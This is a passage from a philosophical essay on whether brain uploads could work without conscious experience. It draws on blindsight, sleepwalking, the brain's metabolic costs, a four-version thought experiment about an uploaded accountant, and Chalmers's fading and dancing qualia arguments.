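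Reports of awareness aren't always a sign of useful vision either. In *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016) found that a patient called SL seemed to have blindsight on one measure and degraded vision on another. Michel and Lau point out that she reported awareness more than half the time, although she performed at chance in four of the five tasks. She may have known that something had appeared without experiencing the features she had to judge.

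GY's bets are the best evidence against Phillips, but they directly show only that GY could not monitor his vision on the blind side. If Block is right that people experience more than they can access, GY may have had experiences there that he could not use in placing a bet. How researchers interpret the bets therefore depends heavily on what they assume at the start, and in *Scepticism about Unconscious Perception is the Default Hypothesis* Phillips argues that they should presume perception to be conscious until someone shows otherwise.

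Even if the majority is right, blindsight gives the upload scenario only limited support. GY heard his instructions, felt the buttons and saw the left half of the room normally. He lacked experience in only part of one sense, and his task was simple. An upload would have to do complex work, such as drafting a contract, with no experience at all.

### The zombies within

Vision can also guide skilled movements that a person cannot explain. According to *Rehabilitation of homonymous hemianopia*, some patients turn a hand to match the angle of a small line in their blind field while denying that they are aware of it. In 1991 the neuroscientists Melvyn Goodale and David Milner and their colleagues described the best-known case, a woman called DF who did not have blindsight. Brain damage from carbon monoxide had left her able to see colours and textures but not shapes. She could not say how a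 slot was tilted, or turn a card to show its angle, but when they asked her to post the card through the slot, she turned it correctly as her hand moved forward.

DF certainly had some visual experience of the slot, since she could see its colour. But she seems to have had no experience of its angle, or one too faint to describe. The skill also failed after a short delay. In later tests, when DF reached for an object that the experimenters had hidden two seconds earlier, she no longer opened her fingers to fit its size.

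Cases like DF's led Francis Crick and the neuroscientist Christof Koch to propose that everyone's brain contains "zombie" systems. In their 2001 article *The Zombie Within*, they described these systems as fast, specialised and rather stereotyped. One might move the eyes, another keep the body upright, and another shape the hand to grasp a cup. If the person experiences the result at all, it is only after the movement has begun. A slower conscious system deals with whatever these systems cannot handle.

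Unlike the complete zombies of philosophy, these zombies are parts of a conscious person. Crick and Koch asked why people are not made entirely of them. They suggested that a brain would need too many of them, and that it is more efficient to form one good summary of the situation and make it available to the parts of the brain that plan.

That answer may not hold for uploads. A brain has room for a limited number of specialist systems, but an upload could rent a new one whenever it needed one, as in Bostrom's outsourcing scenario. It would still need something to choose between these systems when their outputs conflicted, and to detect when none of them suited the task. In people, Crick and Koch assign this work to the conscious system.

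### Sleepwalkers, seizures and absent-minded drivers

Sleepwalkers seem closer to complete zombies, because the whole person is acting. Most get out of bed, walk about and perhaps open a cupboard, but a few do much more. In 1987 a Canadian, Kenneth Parks, drove about 23 kilometres to his in-laws' home, killed his mother-in-law and badly injured his father-in-law. A jury accepted expert evidence that he had been sleepwalking and acquitted him.

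Sleepwalking begins when someone wakes only partly from deep sleep. Claudio Bassetti and colleagues scanned a sixteen-year-old during an episode in 2000 and found less blood flow in parts of his frontal and parietal cortex than awake people have. Sleepwalkers often describe brief scenes that fit what they did, such as a ceiling about to fall, so the reduced blood flow may not mean that he had no experience.

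Francesca Siclari's research group examined whether such experiences are absent or forgotten by interviewing sleepers in the laboratory immediately after an episode. Their 2024 paper, *Shared EEG correlates between non-REM parasomnia experiences and dreams*, reports that sleepers described an experience after slightly more than half of the episodes. After about a quarter, they felt that they had experienced something but could not say what. They reported no experience after only about a fifth. Interviews the next morning would probably have produced many more reports of no experience. In the remaining fifth, the sleepers may have experienced nothing, or they may have forgotten the experience before the interview.

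Some epileptic seizures produce *automatisms*, actions that a person performs during the seizure without apparent awareness. They are usually simple, such as smacking the lips or plucking at clothes. In *The Mystery of the Mind* (1975), the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield described more complex ones. One patient, a piano student, would pause briefly as a seizure began and then continue to play with considerable dexterity. Another made his way home through busy streets. A third kept driving, and might discover later that he had gone through one or more red lights.

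Penfield believed that these patients temporarily became automatons. He also noted that they formed no memories during the attack, which makes it hard to know what, if anything, it was like for them. In a related condition, transient epileptic amnesia, people hold sensible conversations throughout an attack and later remember little or none of it. Anyone who relied on their memories would conclude that they had been zombies during the attack, though the people they talked to would disagree.

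Healthy people have a milder version of this. The philosopher David Armstrong wrote about a long-distance lorry driver who "comes to" after many miles and realises that he has no idea how he drove them, though he must have steered round bends and braked for other vehicles. People often mean something like this when they speak of running on autopilot.

Armstrong thought that the driver perceived the road but lacked *introspective consciousness*, an awareness of his own perceiving. Philosophers who think that a state is conscious only if the person is in some way aware of being in it would say that the driver's perceptions of the road were unconscious. Others think that he experienced the road in the ordinary way but paid it little attention. Daniel Dennett suggested instead that the driver was conscious all along but kept forgetting. If a passenger had asked about the car in front, the driver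 could probably have described it.

The driver's case is the weakest of these as evidence for work without experience, because he was having plenty of other experience at the time. He may have been rehearsing an argument with his brother, which autopilot left him free to do.

### What practice and effort cost

Practised tasks take less attention and may also take less energy. In 1992 the psychologist Richard Haier and colleagues measured how much glucose each part of the brain used in eight young men playing Tetris. The men then practised daily for four to eight weeks. Their scores rose more than sevenfold, while glucose use fell in surface regions of the brain. In several areas, it fell most in the players who improved most. Haier proposed that learning lets the brain stop using areas that contribute little to the task.

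This result supports the upload scenario less than it first seems to. The players got better, their play became more automatic, and the scans showed their brains using less glucose, but nothing in the experiment suggests that they experienced less. They were still awake and watching coloured blocks fall. Similarly, an accountant who learns a quicker way to add up a column saves effort while still seeing the figures.

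In any case, mental effort takes little extra energy. Jamadar, Behler and colleagues (2025) review the evidence in *The metabolic costs of cognition* and estimate that a brain working on a goal-directed task uses only about 5% more energy than at rest. The brain runs on about 17 watts, so the extra is less than one watt. Most of the rest goes to upkeep and to activity unrelated to the task, such as consolidating memories. When people start a task, some regions use more fuel and others use less, and making the task harder changes this pattern only slightly.

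Researchers disagree even about this small figure. *An Integrated Perspective of Effort and Perception of Effort* describes a dispute between those who think mental effort takes no energy beyond the baseline and those who cite local rises in brain scans. It is also unclear why effort feels costly. Otto, Westbrook and Daunizeau (2026), in *Why is cognitive effort experienced as costly?*, find that many theories assume the cost without deriving it from anything more basic. *Cognitive cost as dynamic allocation of energetic resources* discusses one proposal, that the cost is a lost opportunity. On this view, someone concentrating on a tax return cannot use the same attention for anything else, and tiredness signals that something else might be more worthwhile. An employer who could run another copy of the worker would have much less reason to care about that lost opportunity.

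The 5% is the difference between two conscious states, work and rest, because a person resting in a scanner is conscious too. Experience itself could use much more than 5%, or nothing. In the model of competing uploads, the 5% can therefore be used only to estimate the saving from removing effort. If effort accounted for all of it, and an upload could somehow work without effort, its resource use would fall from 105 to 100, a saving of 4.8%. Copies with that advantage would need about 283 rounds to grow from one in a million to half of the population.

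To measure what a brain saves by working without experience, we would need to compare two brains doing the same work equally well, one with experience and one without. The brain uses roughly 40% less glucose in deep sleep than when awake, but this doesn't settle the question because it also stops doing nearly all the work people are paid for. The two halves of GY's visual field come closest to the right comparison, and they give little reason to expect that working without experience would save energy. The researchers had to give his good side weaker images to bring its score down to that of his blind side, so the blind side needed a stronger signal for the same result. His injury may explain this, though, and nobody measured the energy used.

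An upload would also use resources differently from a brain. It would have no living cells to maintain. If its program updated every simulated neuron at every time step, it would cost the same to run whether it was proving a theorem or staring at a wall. Its owner could save money only by changing the program, for instance by simulating fewer neurons or skipping idle ones. Someone would then have to find out whether the omitted parts were involved in experience.

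### What autopilot leaves undone

People on autopilot have characteristic weaknesses. Blindsight patients, for example, rarely use their ability without prompting. They guess correctly when an experimenter tells them there is something to guess, but a thirsty patient would probably not reach for a glass of water in the blind field. TN is a partial exception. *Unconscious knowledge* stresses that nobody told him to go round the obstacles, although he was walking down the corridor at the researchers' request.

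People also have trouble following new rules without conscious experience. *The nature of blindsight* describes a test in which GY had to give the opposite of the correct answer, for example "right" if an arrow pointed left. His accuracy fell to chance, although he did well when he only had to report the direction. Penfield's driver could keep the car on the road but missed red lights, and his pianist could play a piece he knew. None of them could explain what they were doing, and GY could not tell which of his answers to trust.

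The philosopher John Searle used Penfield's patients to argue that consciousness makes behaviour flexible and creative. Global workspace theory attributes this flexibility to the brain's broadcasting of information. If either account is right, uploads without experience would do non-routine work poorly, and competition would keep conscious uploads from being replaced. This would fit Hanson's reply that stray thoughts help workers notice problems.

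Block objected in 1995 that Searle's inference conflates subjective experience with access consciousness. The patients may have lacked subjective experience, but they also lacked access consciousness, which is enough to explain their rigid behaviour. The cases therefore do not show that experience contributes anything of its own. Block illustrated the difference with an imagined "superblindsighter", someone who has learned to prompt himself. The knowledge that there is an X on his left simply comes to him, and he can use it as he likes, but he has no visual experience of the X. An upload that worked like this with all its senses would be the worker the scenario requires.

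Nobody has found a human superblindsighter. A monkey called Helen, who had lost her primary visual cortex, may have come close. In *Phenomenal consciousness*, the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey reports that he rewatched his old films of her and noticed her hesitating. In one, she stops at an obstacle, leans left, leans right and then goes left. In another, she stares at a peanut just out of reach, prepares to stretch out her arm and decides against it. Humphrey thinks that Helen knew what she was looking at and chose what to do, but he assumes that she had no visual sensations. He suspects that human patients do worse because most of them still have normal sight on one side. This suggestion depends on his assumption about Helen, who could not be asked whether she saw the peanut faintly.

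Experience does not always help. *Functional blindsight and its diagnosis* describes a patient, JK, whose remaining conscious vision makes his movements worse. Another patient, DB, sometimes guessed better when the experimenters arranged the test so that he was aware of nothing. Some philosophers, called *epiphenomenalists*, hold that experience never affects behaviour. If they are right, a worker who lost it would lose no ability. But removing it might not save money, because the brain processes that produce it might still be needed.

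The philosopher Susan Schneider has made the most direct argument from human autopilot to minds that no longer need experience. In *It May Not Feel Like Anything To Be an Alien* (Nautilus, 2016), she observes that people need conscious attention mainly to learn new tasks. A superintelligent machine would be an expert in everything, so perhaps nothing would be new to it. It could leave everything to nonconscious processing, like an experienced driver on a familiar road. Dropping consciousness would then be more efficient, so the most intelligent systems would lack it.

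The argument works only if the driver had no experience of the road, but it is more likely that he experienced it without paying attention, or forgot it afterwards. The argument also assumes that experts stop meeting new situations. A lawyer who knows all of contract law still receives contracts she has never read, from clients who change their minds, and her opponents are experts too. An economy full of competing specialists might produce more surprises than there are now. Schneider's own later work with Mandik, *How Philosophy of Mind can Shape the Future*, gives another reason for doubt. They expect that if a chip replaced part of a brain and failed to support experience, the person would report the loss or behave oddly, as people with blindsight do. An upload that lost experience in that way would work less well, at least until somebody repaired its behaviour.

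Schneider's Nautilus article also suggests that engineers might deliberately look for designs that feel nothing, because a company whose machines turned out to be conscious could be accused of slavery or banned from using them. For an employer of uploads, avoiding wages, rest periods and lawsuits could easily be worth more than a 5% saving in computing. The employer could also avoid these obligations without removing experience from its uploads, by persuading a court that they never had any.

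## Which kind of zombie an upload on autopilot would be

An employer might tell a court that its uploads are zombies, and the court should then ask what kind. If an upload performed the same computation as a conscious person, the employer would have to argue that chips cannot support experience. If engineers had cut the program down to save money, the employer could argue that the cuts had removed whatever produced the experience. If the upload were physically identical to a conscious one, no evidence about its workings could support the employer's claim.

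### Four versions of one accountant

Suppose a firm scans the brain of Ruth, an accountant, and runs her in four versions.

- The full emulation reproduces all the processing in Ruth's brain, neuron by neuron.
- The upload on autopilot is the same program with some of the processing paused during working hours. The engineers might stop simulating the parts that handle taste, daydreams and the feeling of sitting in a chair, and start them again at six o'clock.
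- The compressed upload is a smaller program that gives the same output as the full emulation for every possible input, by whatever method is cheapest.
- The replayed recording is a stored copy of everything that happened inside the full emulation on one particular Monday. The computer steps through the stored states in order, without working any of them out.

The table compares each version with Ruth herself and shows which kind of zombie it would be if it had no experience.

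| Version | Same physical make-up? | Same computation? | Same behaviour? | Kind of zombie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full emulation | No | Yes | Yes | Computational |
| Upload on autopilot | No | Only in the parts still running | At work, if the job needs none of the paused parts | Behavioural |
| Compressed upload | No | No | Yes | Behavioural |
| Replayed recording | No | No | Only if Monday repeats itself exactly | Behavioural at most, and only for that day |

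None of the four can be Ruth's p-zombie, since they all run on chips. It is harder to say whether two systems perform the same computation. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) treats computation as what a system does with information, described without the details of the hardware, but such a description can be coarse or fine. Suppose two programs sort a thousand invoices by date. One compares every invoice with every other, which takes 499,500 comparisons. The other sorts small piles and merges them, which takes about 10,000. Both sort invoices, so they perform the same computation on a coarse description, but not on a fine one that includes their steps. The table uses a fine description, at the level of neurons. If experience depended only on coarser features of the computation, the compressed upload might share them all and be as conscious as Ruth.

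The upload on autopilot would pass for Ruth as long as nobody needed the paused parts. If a client at a virtual lunch asked how the soup tasted, it might have no answer. "On autopilot" could also describe a full emulation of Ruth on a day when she did the accounts absent-mindedly. If Ruth had no experience of the figures that day, a faithful copy would have none either. That copy would not be a zombie, because a zombie lacks experience that its conscious counterpart has.

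Behavioural zombies are the least mysterious kind. SelfAwarePatterns' *The problems with philosophical zombies* (2016) calls them more coherent than p-zombies, because some other physical mechanism can do for them whatever experience does for people. Their existence would be compatible with physicalism, since different physical mechanisms might produce the same behaviour.

### Whether a recording computes anything

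The recording is the strangest of the four, because every state it passes through also occurred in the full emulation. In *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022) imagined something similar in a living brain. They asked what would happen if someone recorded every neuron's firing during a conscious experience and then played it back into the same neurons.

The same researchers later simulated a very small version of the experiment in *Does neural computation feel like something?* (2025). Their artificial brain had five neurons and two input nodes. Green light switched on both nodes, and all five neurons fired. Red or blue light switched on only one node, and a single neuron fired. They recorded each neuron's voltage under green light and played it back through a voltage clamp, a device that monitors a neuron's voltage and injects current whenever it departs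 from a set value.

When the network received red light during the playback, the clamp supplied the missing signal, and all five neurons fired as if the light were green. When the network received green light, the clamp had nothing to correct and injected no current, so the neurons drove one another just as they would have with the clamp switched off. Yet the network could no longer respond differently to red light.

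Gidon and colleagues think this is awkward for functionalists. A computation includes what the system would have done with other inputs. If experience depends on computation, then switching on a device that never intervenes could change or even end someone's experience.

A functionalist could accept that an upload's experience depends on what it would have done in other circumstances. A working smoke alarm and one with a flat battery are both silent in a clean kitchen, but only the working one is monitoring the air. Experience, however, seems less like monitoring than like something that happens at a particular moment. It is odd to suppose that Ruth's headache at noon depends on what her brain would have done if the telephone had rung. The researchers point out that integrated information theory has the same odd implication.

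Ruth's recording is easier to classify than the clamped network because it doesn't respond to its input. It gives Monday's answers whatever Tuesday's client asks. Nobody would use it for work, since a copy of Monday's finished accounts would be just as useful and much cheaper.

### The argument from cost

The upload on autopilot could also be compared with a full emulation instead of with Ruth. Suppose that the full emulation has experience and takes 1 unit of resources a round to run, while the upload on autopilot has no experience and takes 0.9, like the copies in the model of competition. The upload cannot be a p-zombie of the emulation, even though they use the same type of computer and produce the same accounts, because a p-zombie would be physically identical to its counterpart and so would need the same resources.

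1. A p-zombie is physically identical to its conscious twin.
2. Physically identical systems in identical surroundings use the same amounts of energy, memory and processor time.
3. The upload on autopilot uses less of these than the full emulation.
4. The two uploads therefore differ physically.
5. The upload on autopilot is therefore not a p-zombie of the full emulation.

Two programs differ physically even when they run on the same type of computer. A running program consists of charges in memory and currents in circuits, and these differ from one program to another. For example, a laptop playing a film gets warmer than an identical model showing a blank page.

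Step 2 is about physical resources, but financial costs can depend on other things. A court might make the employer pay wages to one upload but not to its physical twin, making the twin cheaper. Nothing inside the machines could justify treating them differently, so the court would have to rely on something outside them, such as a manufacturer's certificate.

So competition cannot favour p-zombies, even if they are possible. A p-zombie would cost 1 unit, like its conscious twin, and earn the same wage. If one upload in a million were a p-zombie at the start, about one in a million would still be a p-zombie after 131 rounds, apart from the effects of chance.

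Robinson, Maley and Piccinini (2015) similarly argue in *Is Consciousness a Spandrel?* that natural selection cannot distinguish an animal that performs a function with experience from one that performs it equally well without. A footnote mentions an exception. If two ways of computing the same behaviour used different amounts of energy, selection would favour the one that used less. The fear that competition will remove experience from uploads depends on that exception.

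The same paper suggests that experience may be a by-product of something useful, like the blind spot in the eye, which exists only because the optic nerve leaves through a hole in the retina. A digital camera's sensor has no such hole, so the camera has no blind spot, even though its designers never set out to remove one. If experience is a by-product of how brains are wired, engineers who rewired an upload to save energy might also remove it without meaning to.

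### What a difference in cost leaves open

The physical difference between the two uploads may have nothing to do with experience. Suppose the engineers stop simulating the nerves of Ruth's gut, which cuts computation by 9.9%, and simplify the timing of signals in her cortex, which cuts it by another 0.1%. An auditor who asks why this version needs less computation will find the gut change first and may never consider the timing, even if experience depended on it. It is also possible that neither change affects experience and the two uploads are equally conscious.

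The difference does not have to appear in behaviour either. The two sorting programs return the same list of invoices, so a client who sees only the list cannot tell which program produced it.

A low need for computing resources is not even a sign that experience is missing. The purest behavioural zombie would be a lookup table, which stores a ready-made answer for every input. Hoel (2026), in *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)*, proposes making AI systems more like such tables so that they are less likely to be conscious. He argues that a table has almost no inner workings to which a theory of consciousness could apply. But a table that stood in for Ruth would need an entry for every conversation she might have. If a client could send any of 1,000 messages at each turn, a conversation of 20 turns would require about 10⁶⁰ entries, which is roughly ten billion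 times the number of atoms in the Earth and would take far more storage than the full emulation.

### An upload's own zombie twin

If the upload on autopilot has no experience, it doesn't differ from its own p-zombie twin. The twin would be an atom-for-atom copy of the upload with the experience left out. Since the upload has no experience to leave out, the copy would just be a second upload on autopilot.

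People who ask whether an upload "is a p-zombie" therefore need to say whose p-zombie they mean. If p-zombies are possible, Ruth might have a p-zombie twin, and so might the full emulation if it is conscious. The upload on autopilot isn't either one's twin, because it differs physically from both.

Dualists can ask whether an upload without experience could have a physically identical twin that was conscious. Nothing physical rules this out if the physical facts do not fix the facts about experience, but physicalists have to rule it out. Suppose an employer runs a thousand copies of one program on identical machines with identical inputs. According to physicalism, either all the copies have experience or none does, so a court would need to examine only one. Real machines are never identical atom for atom, but a physicalist would want a reason to think such small differences mattered.

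### How dualists and epiphenomenalists might reply

The argument is about physical resources, and two systems that use different amounts of them must differ physically. A dualist might reply that experience is non-physical and could use resources of its own, which a p-zombie would save, but the physical difference would remain. If one computer draws 100 watts and another draws 90, the currents in the two machines differ somewhere, even if a soul is making the first computer draw the extra 10 watts.

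This dualist would also have trouble with the definition of a p-zombie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that p-zombies obey the *causal closure* of the physical, the principle that every physical event with a cause has a sufficient physical cause. An upload whose power consumption depended partly on a soul would break this principle, so it could not have a p-zombie twin.

Chalmers does not need such a reply, because he thinks laws of nature tie experience to organisation. If they do, an upload could lose its experience only if its organisation changed, which would be a physical difference.

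The hardest case is a dualism without such laws, on which one of two physically identical uploads might happen to have experience and the other might not. P-zombies could then exist among uploads, and the argument from cost does not rule them out. But each would cost as much as its conscious twin, so its employer would gain nothing by preferring it. The employer would also have no way to find out which of the two it was.

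Epiphenomenalists may object that experience has no physical effects, so removing it cannot save anything. On their view, experience itself would use no energy, but the saving would have to come from the physical processing that produces it, so step 4 still holds.

The Victorian biologist T. H. Huxley compared consciousness to a locomotive's steam whistle, which has no influence on the engine's machinery. But a whistle uses steam, so a railway that removed its whistles would save a little coal and have physically different locomotives. A shadow is a better comparison for epiphenomenalists because it uses no resources, so nobody could save anything by removing it alone. An owner who knocks down a wall to save on repairs, though, also removes its shadow. Engineers who cut processing out of an upload might remove its experience in the same way, and if that processing did nothing useful, the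 upload's work would not change.

### Why physicalists can accept c-zombies

If the full emulation had no experience, it would be a c-zombie, and physicalism does not rule that out.

Physicalists reject p-zombies because they believe nothing non-physical exists that could be missing. In *Zombies and the Function of Consciousness*, Flanagan and Polger (1995) defend the view that a creature could in principle perform any intelligent activity without consciousness. But they note that anyone who identifies mental states with brain states will deny that two brains could be in exactly the same state when only one of them is conscious. That denial applies to identical brains, not to a brain and the computer chips running an upload of it.

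A physicalist can therefore reject functionalism, as some biological theorists do. Supporters of integrated information theory also reject it. *Consciousness* (2014) explains their view that a simulation of every neuron would not be conscious, just as a simulated star would not bend the space around the computer.

Alternatively, chips might be unable to perform the brain's computation at all, perhaps because it depends on physical details too fine for any practical program to capture. The upload would then behave differently from Ruth, so it would be a failed copy rather than a c-zombie.

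The similar names cause confusion. *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (2019), for example, applies the term "philosophical zombie" to a system that changes state just as a conscious one does but is wired differently. That difference is physical, so the system is a c-zombie, not a p-zombie. An argument that p-zombies are impossible does not show that this system is conscious.

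Some recent writers argue that running a computation could never be enough for experience. *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), published by Google DeepMind, argues that computation is a description and doesn't happen in a machine by itself, because a chip's voltages vary continuously and a being that already has experience must decide which count as 0 and which as 1. If this is right, every full emulation on an ordinary computer could be a c-zombie.

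*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) agrees that describing a system as a computer cannot make it conscious, but argues that a machine's physical activity may have the same relevant organisation as a brain's, whether or not anyone describes it. If consciousness is computational, a machine with that organisation would be conscious. This seems a fair answer to the claim that computation exists only for an interpreter, since the emulation's voltages could move the parts of a printer even if nobody read them as numbers. The argument does not show that such organisation is enough for experience, which opponents of functionalism deny.

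### Whether c-zombies would make experience idle

Critics of c-zombies argue that their existence would imply that experience has no effect on behavior. Suppose Ruth says she has a headache, and the full emulation says so too, after the same signals in the same order. If the emulation feels no pain, the signals alone can produce the words. Ruth's pain then seems to contribute nothing to what she says, as epiphenomenalists believe.

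That conclusion is hard to avoid for p-zombies, but a c-zombie's words have different physical causes from the words of the person it copies. A dialysis machine cleans blood without nephrons, the tiny filtering units in a kidney, but this doesn't show that nephrons do nothing in people. Similarly, Ruth's pain might be a physical state of her neurons that causes her to complain, while the emulation complains because of a state of its chips that is not a pain. A physicalist can therefore believe in c-zombies without being an epiphenomenalist.

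Critics answer that the comparison ignores what the engineers were trying to build. The dialysis machine was designed to clean blood, but nobody designed the emulation to talk about headaches. It does so because engineers copied, one by one, the neurons that produced such talk in the original. Critics say it would be a remarkable coincidence if the copy talked about experience for reasons unrelated to experience. Defenders reply that it would be no coincidence, because the engineers made each simulated neuron respond as the original did, which guarantees the same words whether or not the emulation feels anything.

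That reply deals with the coincidence, but it gives Ruth's pain only a small role. Suppose a brass key and a plastic copy both open a lock. The brass key turns the lock because of its shape, and the brass makes no difference. If c-zombies are possible, the painfulness of Ruth's headache may be like the brass. Her headache would cause her to complain, but only because her neurons pass on the right signals, not because it hurts. Many people who dislike epiphenomenalism will dislike this view for the same reason, although it is not strictly epiphenomenalism, since the headache has effects.

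The emulation would also copy Ruth's opinion on whether chips can feel. If she is convinced they cannot, an emulation that learned it was running on chips would probably say that it felt nothing, and might ask for a biological brain.

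## Whether experience can be removed from an upload without changing its behaviour

An emulation of Ruth would complain of headaches just as she does whether or not it felt them, so its reports can't show whether it has experiences. Chalmers instead asks what would happen to a person's experience if engineers replaced the brain one neuron at a time and the person's behaviour never changed. His answer gives some reason to think that a full emulation would not be a zombie, but much less reason to think so of the cheaper programs that an employer would want.

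### Replacing neurons one at a time

The fullest version of the argument is in Chalmers's *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). *Qualia* are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. Chalmers defends the principle that any two systems with the same *functional organisation*, at a fine enough grain, have the same experiences.

A description of a system's functional organisation lists its parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules that determine the system's outputs and how each part's next state depends on the inputs and the present states of all the parts. It leaves out what the parts are made of. The description is detailed enough when it fixes everything the system is disposed to do. Chalmers thinks the level of neurons is probably sufficient for a brain.

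His fading qualia argument runs as follows.

1. Suppose that a robot with chips in place of neurons has the same functional organisation as a conscious person but has no experience.
2. Engineers could turn the person into a copy of the robot by swapping one neuron at a time for a chip that responds to every input as the neuron did. The functional organisation would stay the same throughout.
3. Experience is present at the start and absent at the end, so it must either vanish at a single swap or fade over many.
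4. It is very unlikely to vanish at a single swap.
5. It is very unlikely to fade.
6. The robot therefore probably has experience after all.

In support of step 4, Chalmers points out that engineers could switch back and forth between the crucial neuron and its chip, which would make a whole field of experience disappear and reappear. They could also make the swap in smaller stages, until replacing a few molecules was enough to remove the experience. No known fundamental law of nature contains a jump like that.

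Step 5 depends on the example of Joe, who is halfway through the process and watching a noisy basketball game. If his experience has faded, he may see a tepid pink where he once saw bright red, hear the crowd as a distant rumble, and feel a twinge instead of a throbbing headache. But his functional organisation is normal, so he still praises the vivid uniforms and complains about the noise. He claims to see several shades of red, though they all look the same to him. Joe is rational and conscious, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he experiences and has no way of finding out. In ordinary cases of fading experience, such as falling asleep, people's abilities fade too.

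Chalmers offers this argument as a reason to think one possibility is more plausible than another, not as a proof. It applies to uploads only if chips can do what neurons do.

### Whether anyone could be so mistaken

People with Anton syndrome are blind from brain damage but insist that they can see. Chalmers distinguishes them from Joe because their reasoning is impaired and his is not. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, reports Block's 2023 objection that Joe's introspection gives him the wrong answer every time, which looks like a malfunction. Chalmers calls Joe healthy because his functional organisation is normal, but the dispute is about whether functional organisation is all that matters. Mogensen agrees that the premise needs a firmer basis, though he would not be surprised if somebody found one.

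Anyone who thinks the robot has no experience already believes that it speaks falsely when it says "I see bright red". Joe's words come from the same organisation, so that person needs some other reason to trust them. Chalmers would answer that the robot has no conscious subject who could be mistaken, while Joe is conscious, and conscious, rational people are generally right about what they are experiencing. However, everyone in whom this has been checked had a brain made entirely of neurons. It may well be true of Joe too, but somebody who doubts that chips can support experience has no particular reason to assume so.

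John Searle imagined the halfway stage differently. The patient realises that he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly report seeing a red object. Chalmers has a good reply. The patient's horror and wish to cry out would have to correspond to something in the brain, but the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would have done anyway, and Searle would hardly say that the chips are having the new thoughts.

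One can also defend the view that experience would disappear suddenly. Mogensen discusses a proposal by Sebastián and Martínez, in which the vividness of experience, *H*, changes over time according to the equation d*H*/d*t* = *LH* + *H*³ − *H*⁵, where *L* rises and falls with the number of working neurons. As *L* falls, *H* can settle at a positive value until *L* reaches −1/4, when that value is about 0.71. Below that point *H* can settle only at zero, so losing one more neuron makes experience collapse. Mogensen is unimpressed, because nothing suggests that vividness obeys this equation. Even if it did, *H* would pass through every value between 0.71 and zero on the way down.

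### Switching experience back and forth

The fading argument doesn't show that the robot's experiences would match the person's, because the robot might see blue where the person sees red. The intermediate cases would then see intermediate colours, and none of them would have to be wrong about how vivid or varied their experience was. Chalmers's dancing qualia argument deals with this possibility.

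1. Suppose that the robot has the person's functional organisation but sees blue where the person sees red.
2. Divide the replacement into ten stages, each covering a tenth of the brain. Ten unnoticeable changes cannot add up to the difference between red and blue, so at least one stage must make a noticeable difference.
3. Take the person just before that stage. Install the new chip circuit next to the neurons it would replace, with a switch that connects one or the other to the rest of the brain.
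4. Flip the switch several times while the person looks at an apple. The colour they experience should dance back and forth.
5. Both circuits send the same signals to the rest of the brain, so the person carries on as if nothing had happened.
6. It is extremely implausible that such a change could escape someone who was paying full attention. The robot therefore probably sees red.

The same switch can be used against the idea that the robot sees nothing, because the colour would then alternate between vivid and pale. Chalmers admits that the argument has some small loopholes. It cannot rule out a change too slight to notice, or an unattended one at the edge of the visual field. The loophole that matters most for uploads is speed. A circuit that runs a thousand times faster than neurons could not take over from them in a living brain. Engineers could slow it down for the test, but the test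 would not settle whether speeding it up again would alter the experience. Chalmers thinks it would be arbitrary if speed made a difference when nothing else did.

van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima, in *Let's Dance!*, accuse the argument of equivocation. One way to press such a charge is to distinguish a change in experience from an experience of change. To notice that the apple has turned blue, a person has to compare it with a memory of how it looked a moment ago, and after the switch that comparison gives the same result as before. The change might then be real and also impossible to notice. Chalmers accepts that this is conceivable. He objects that experience and thought would then hang together by a very slender thread, and that people's colours might be dancing all the time as the molecules in their brains change. Still, he seems to have lost some confidence in the argument. In 1995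 he considered it the stronger of the two, but according to Mogensen he now prefers the fading argument.

### Fading without a mistake

Mogensen's own objection is that experience might be lost without vanishing suddenly or growing dim. Suppose, as some biological theorists believe, that an experience is a particular pattern of brain activity. As the chips accumulate, Joe's pattern stays the same, but it becomes unclear whether the thing in his head still counts as a brain.

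Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle that admirers gradually replace with gold. At some stage nobody could truly say either that it is a bronze or that it isn't, but it is never a bronze of anyone else. Similarly, there may be no fact about whether Joe has his old, vivid experience, although he definitely has no paler one. If so, Joe would never be conscious and wrong about what he experiences.

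Some philosophers think that even a vague word like "brain" has a precise boundary that nobody can discover. Mogensen offers them another comparison. If someone writes "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" over and over, pressing more lightly each time, the writing grows fainter but still describes bright socks until it is too faint to be a sentence. Experience might likewise end abruptly because the process that carries it has gradually worn away.

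This answer requires consciousness either to have borderline cases or to end suddenly, and many philosophers find borderline cases hard to accept. Mogensen replies that evolution led from single cells to people by tiny steps, so a sharp line between conscious and unconscious life would be surprising too. The answer also requires that Joe can't lose one part of his experience while keeping the rest. Suppose the engineers replace all the neurons for vision first. A biological theorist would probably say that Joe has gone blind but can still hear. But then Joe has failed to notice his own blindness, and Chalmers's argument applies again. Mogensen therefore has to say that Joe's hearing exists only as part of his total experience. Some philosophers already believe this on other grounds, so they can accept his answer.

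*Quantity of experience* (Bostrom, 2006) suggests instead that the amount of experience fades, not its quality. Bostrom begins with two brains in exactly the same painful state. He argues that they have two separate pains, since otherwise torturing an exact copy of someone already in pain would do no harm. If the universe is infinite, every possible brain state probably occurs somewhere, so if identical brains shared a single pain, nobody could ever add to the pain in the world.

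Bostrom then assumes that the right program would be conscious and considers running it on unreliable hardware, where each logic gate gives the correct output 99% of the time. A run of 1,000 operations would be free of errors about once in 23,000 attempts (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). In that lucky run, the computer passes through the same states as a reliable one. If the gates' outputs were pure chance, a perfect run would only be a coincidence that looked like a computation. Bostrom sees no plausible point between these extremes at which experience could switch off, so he concludes that its quantity falls smoothly as the gates become less reliable. A system might then produce, say, 0.85 of an experience. It would feel just like a whole one, but there would be less of it, in the sense that there is less pain when one person has a headache than when two people do.

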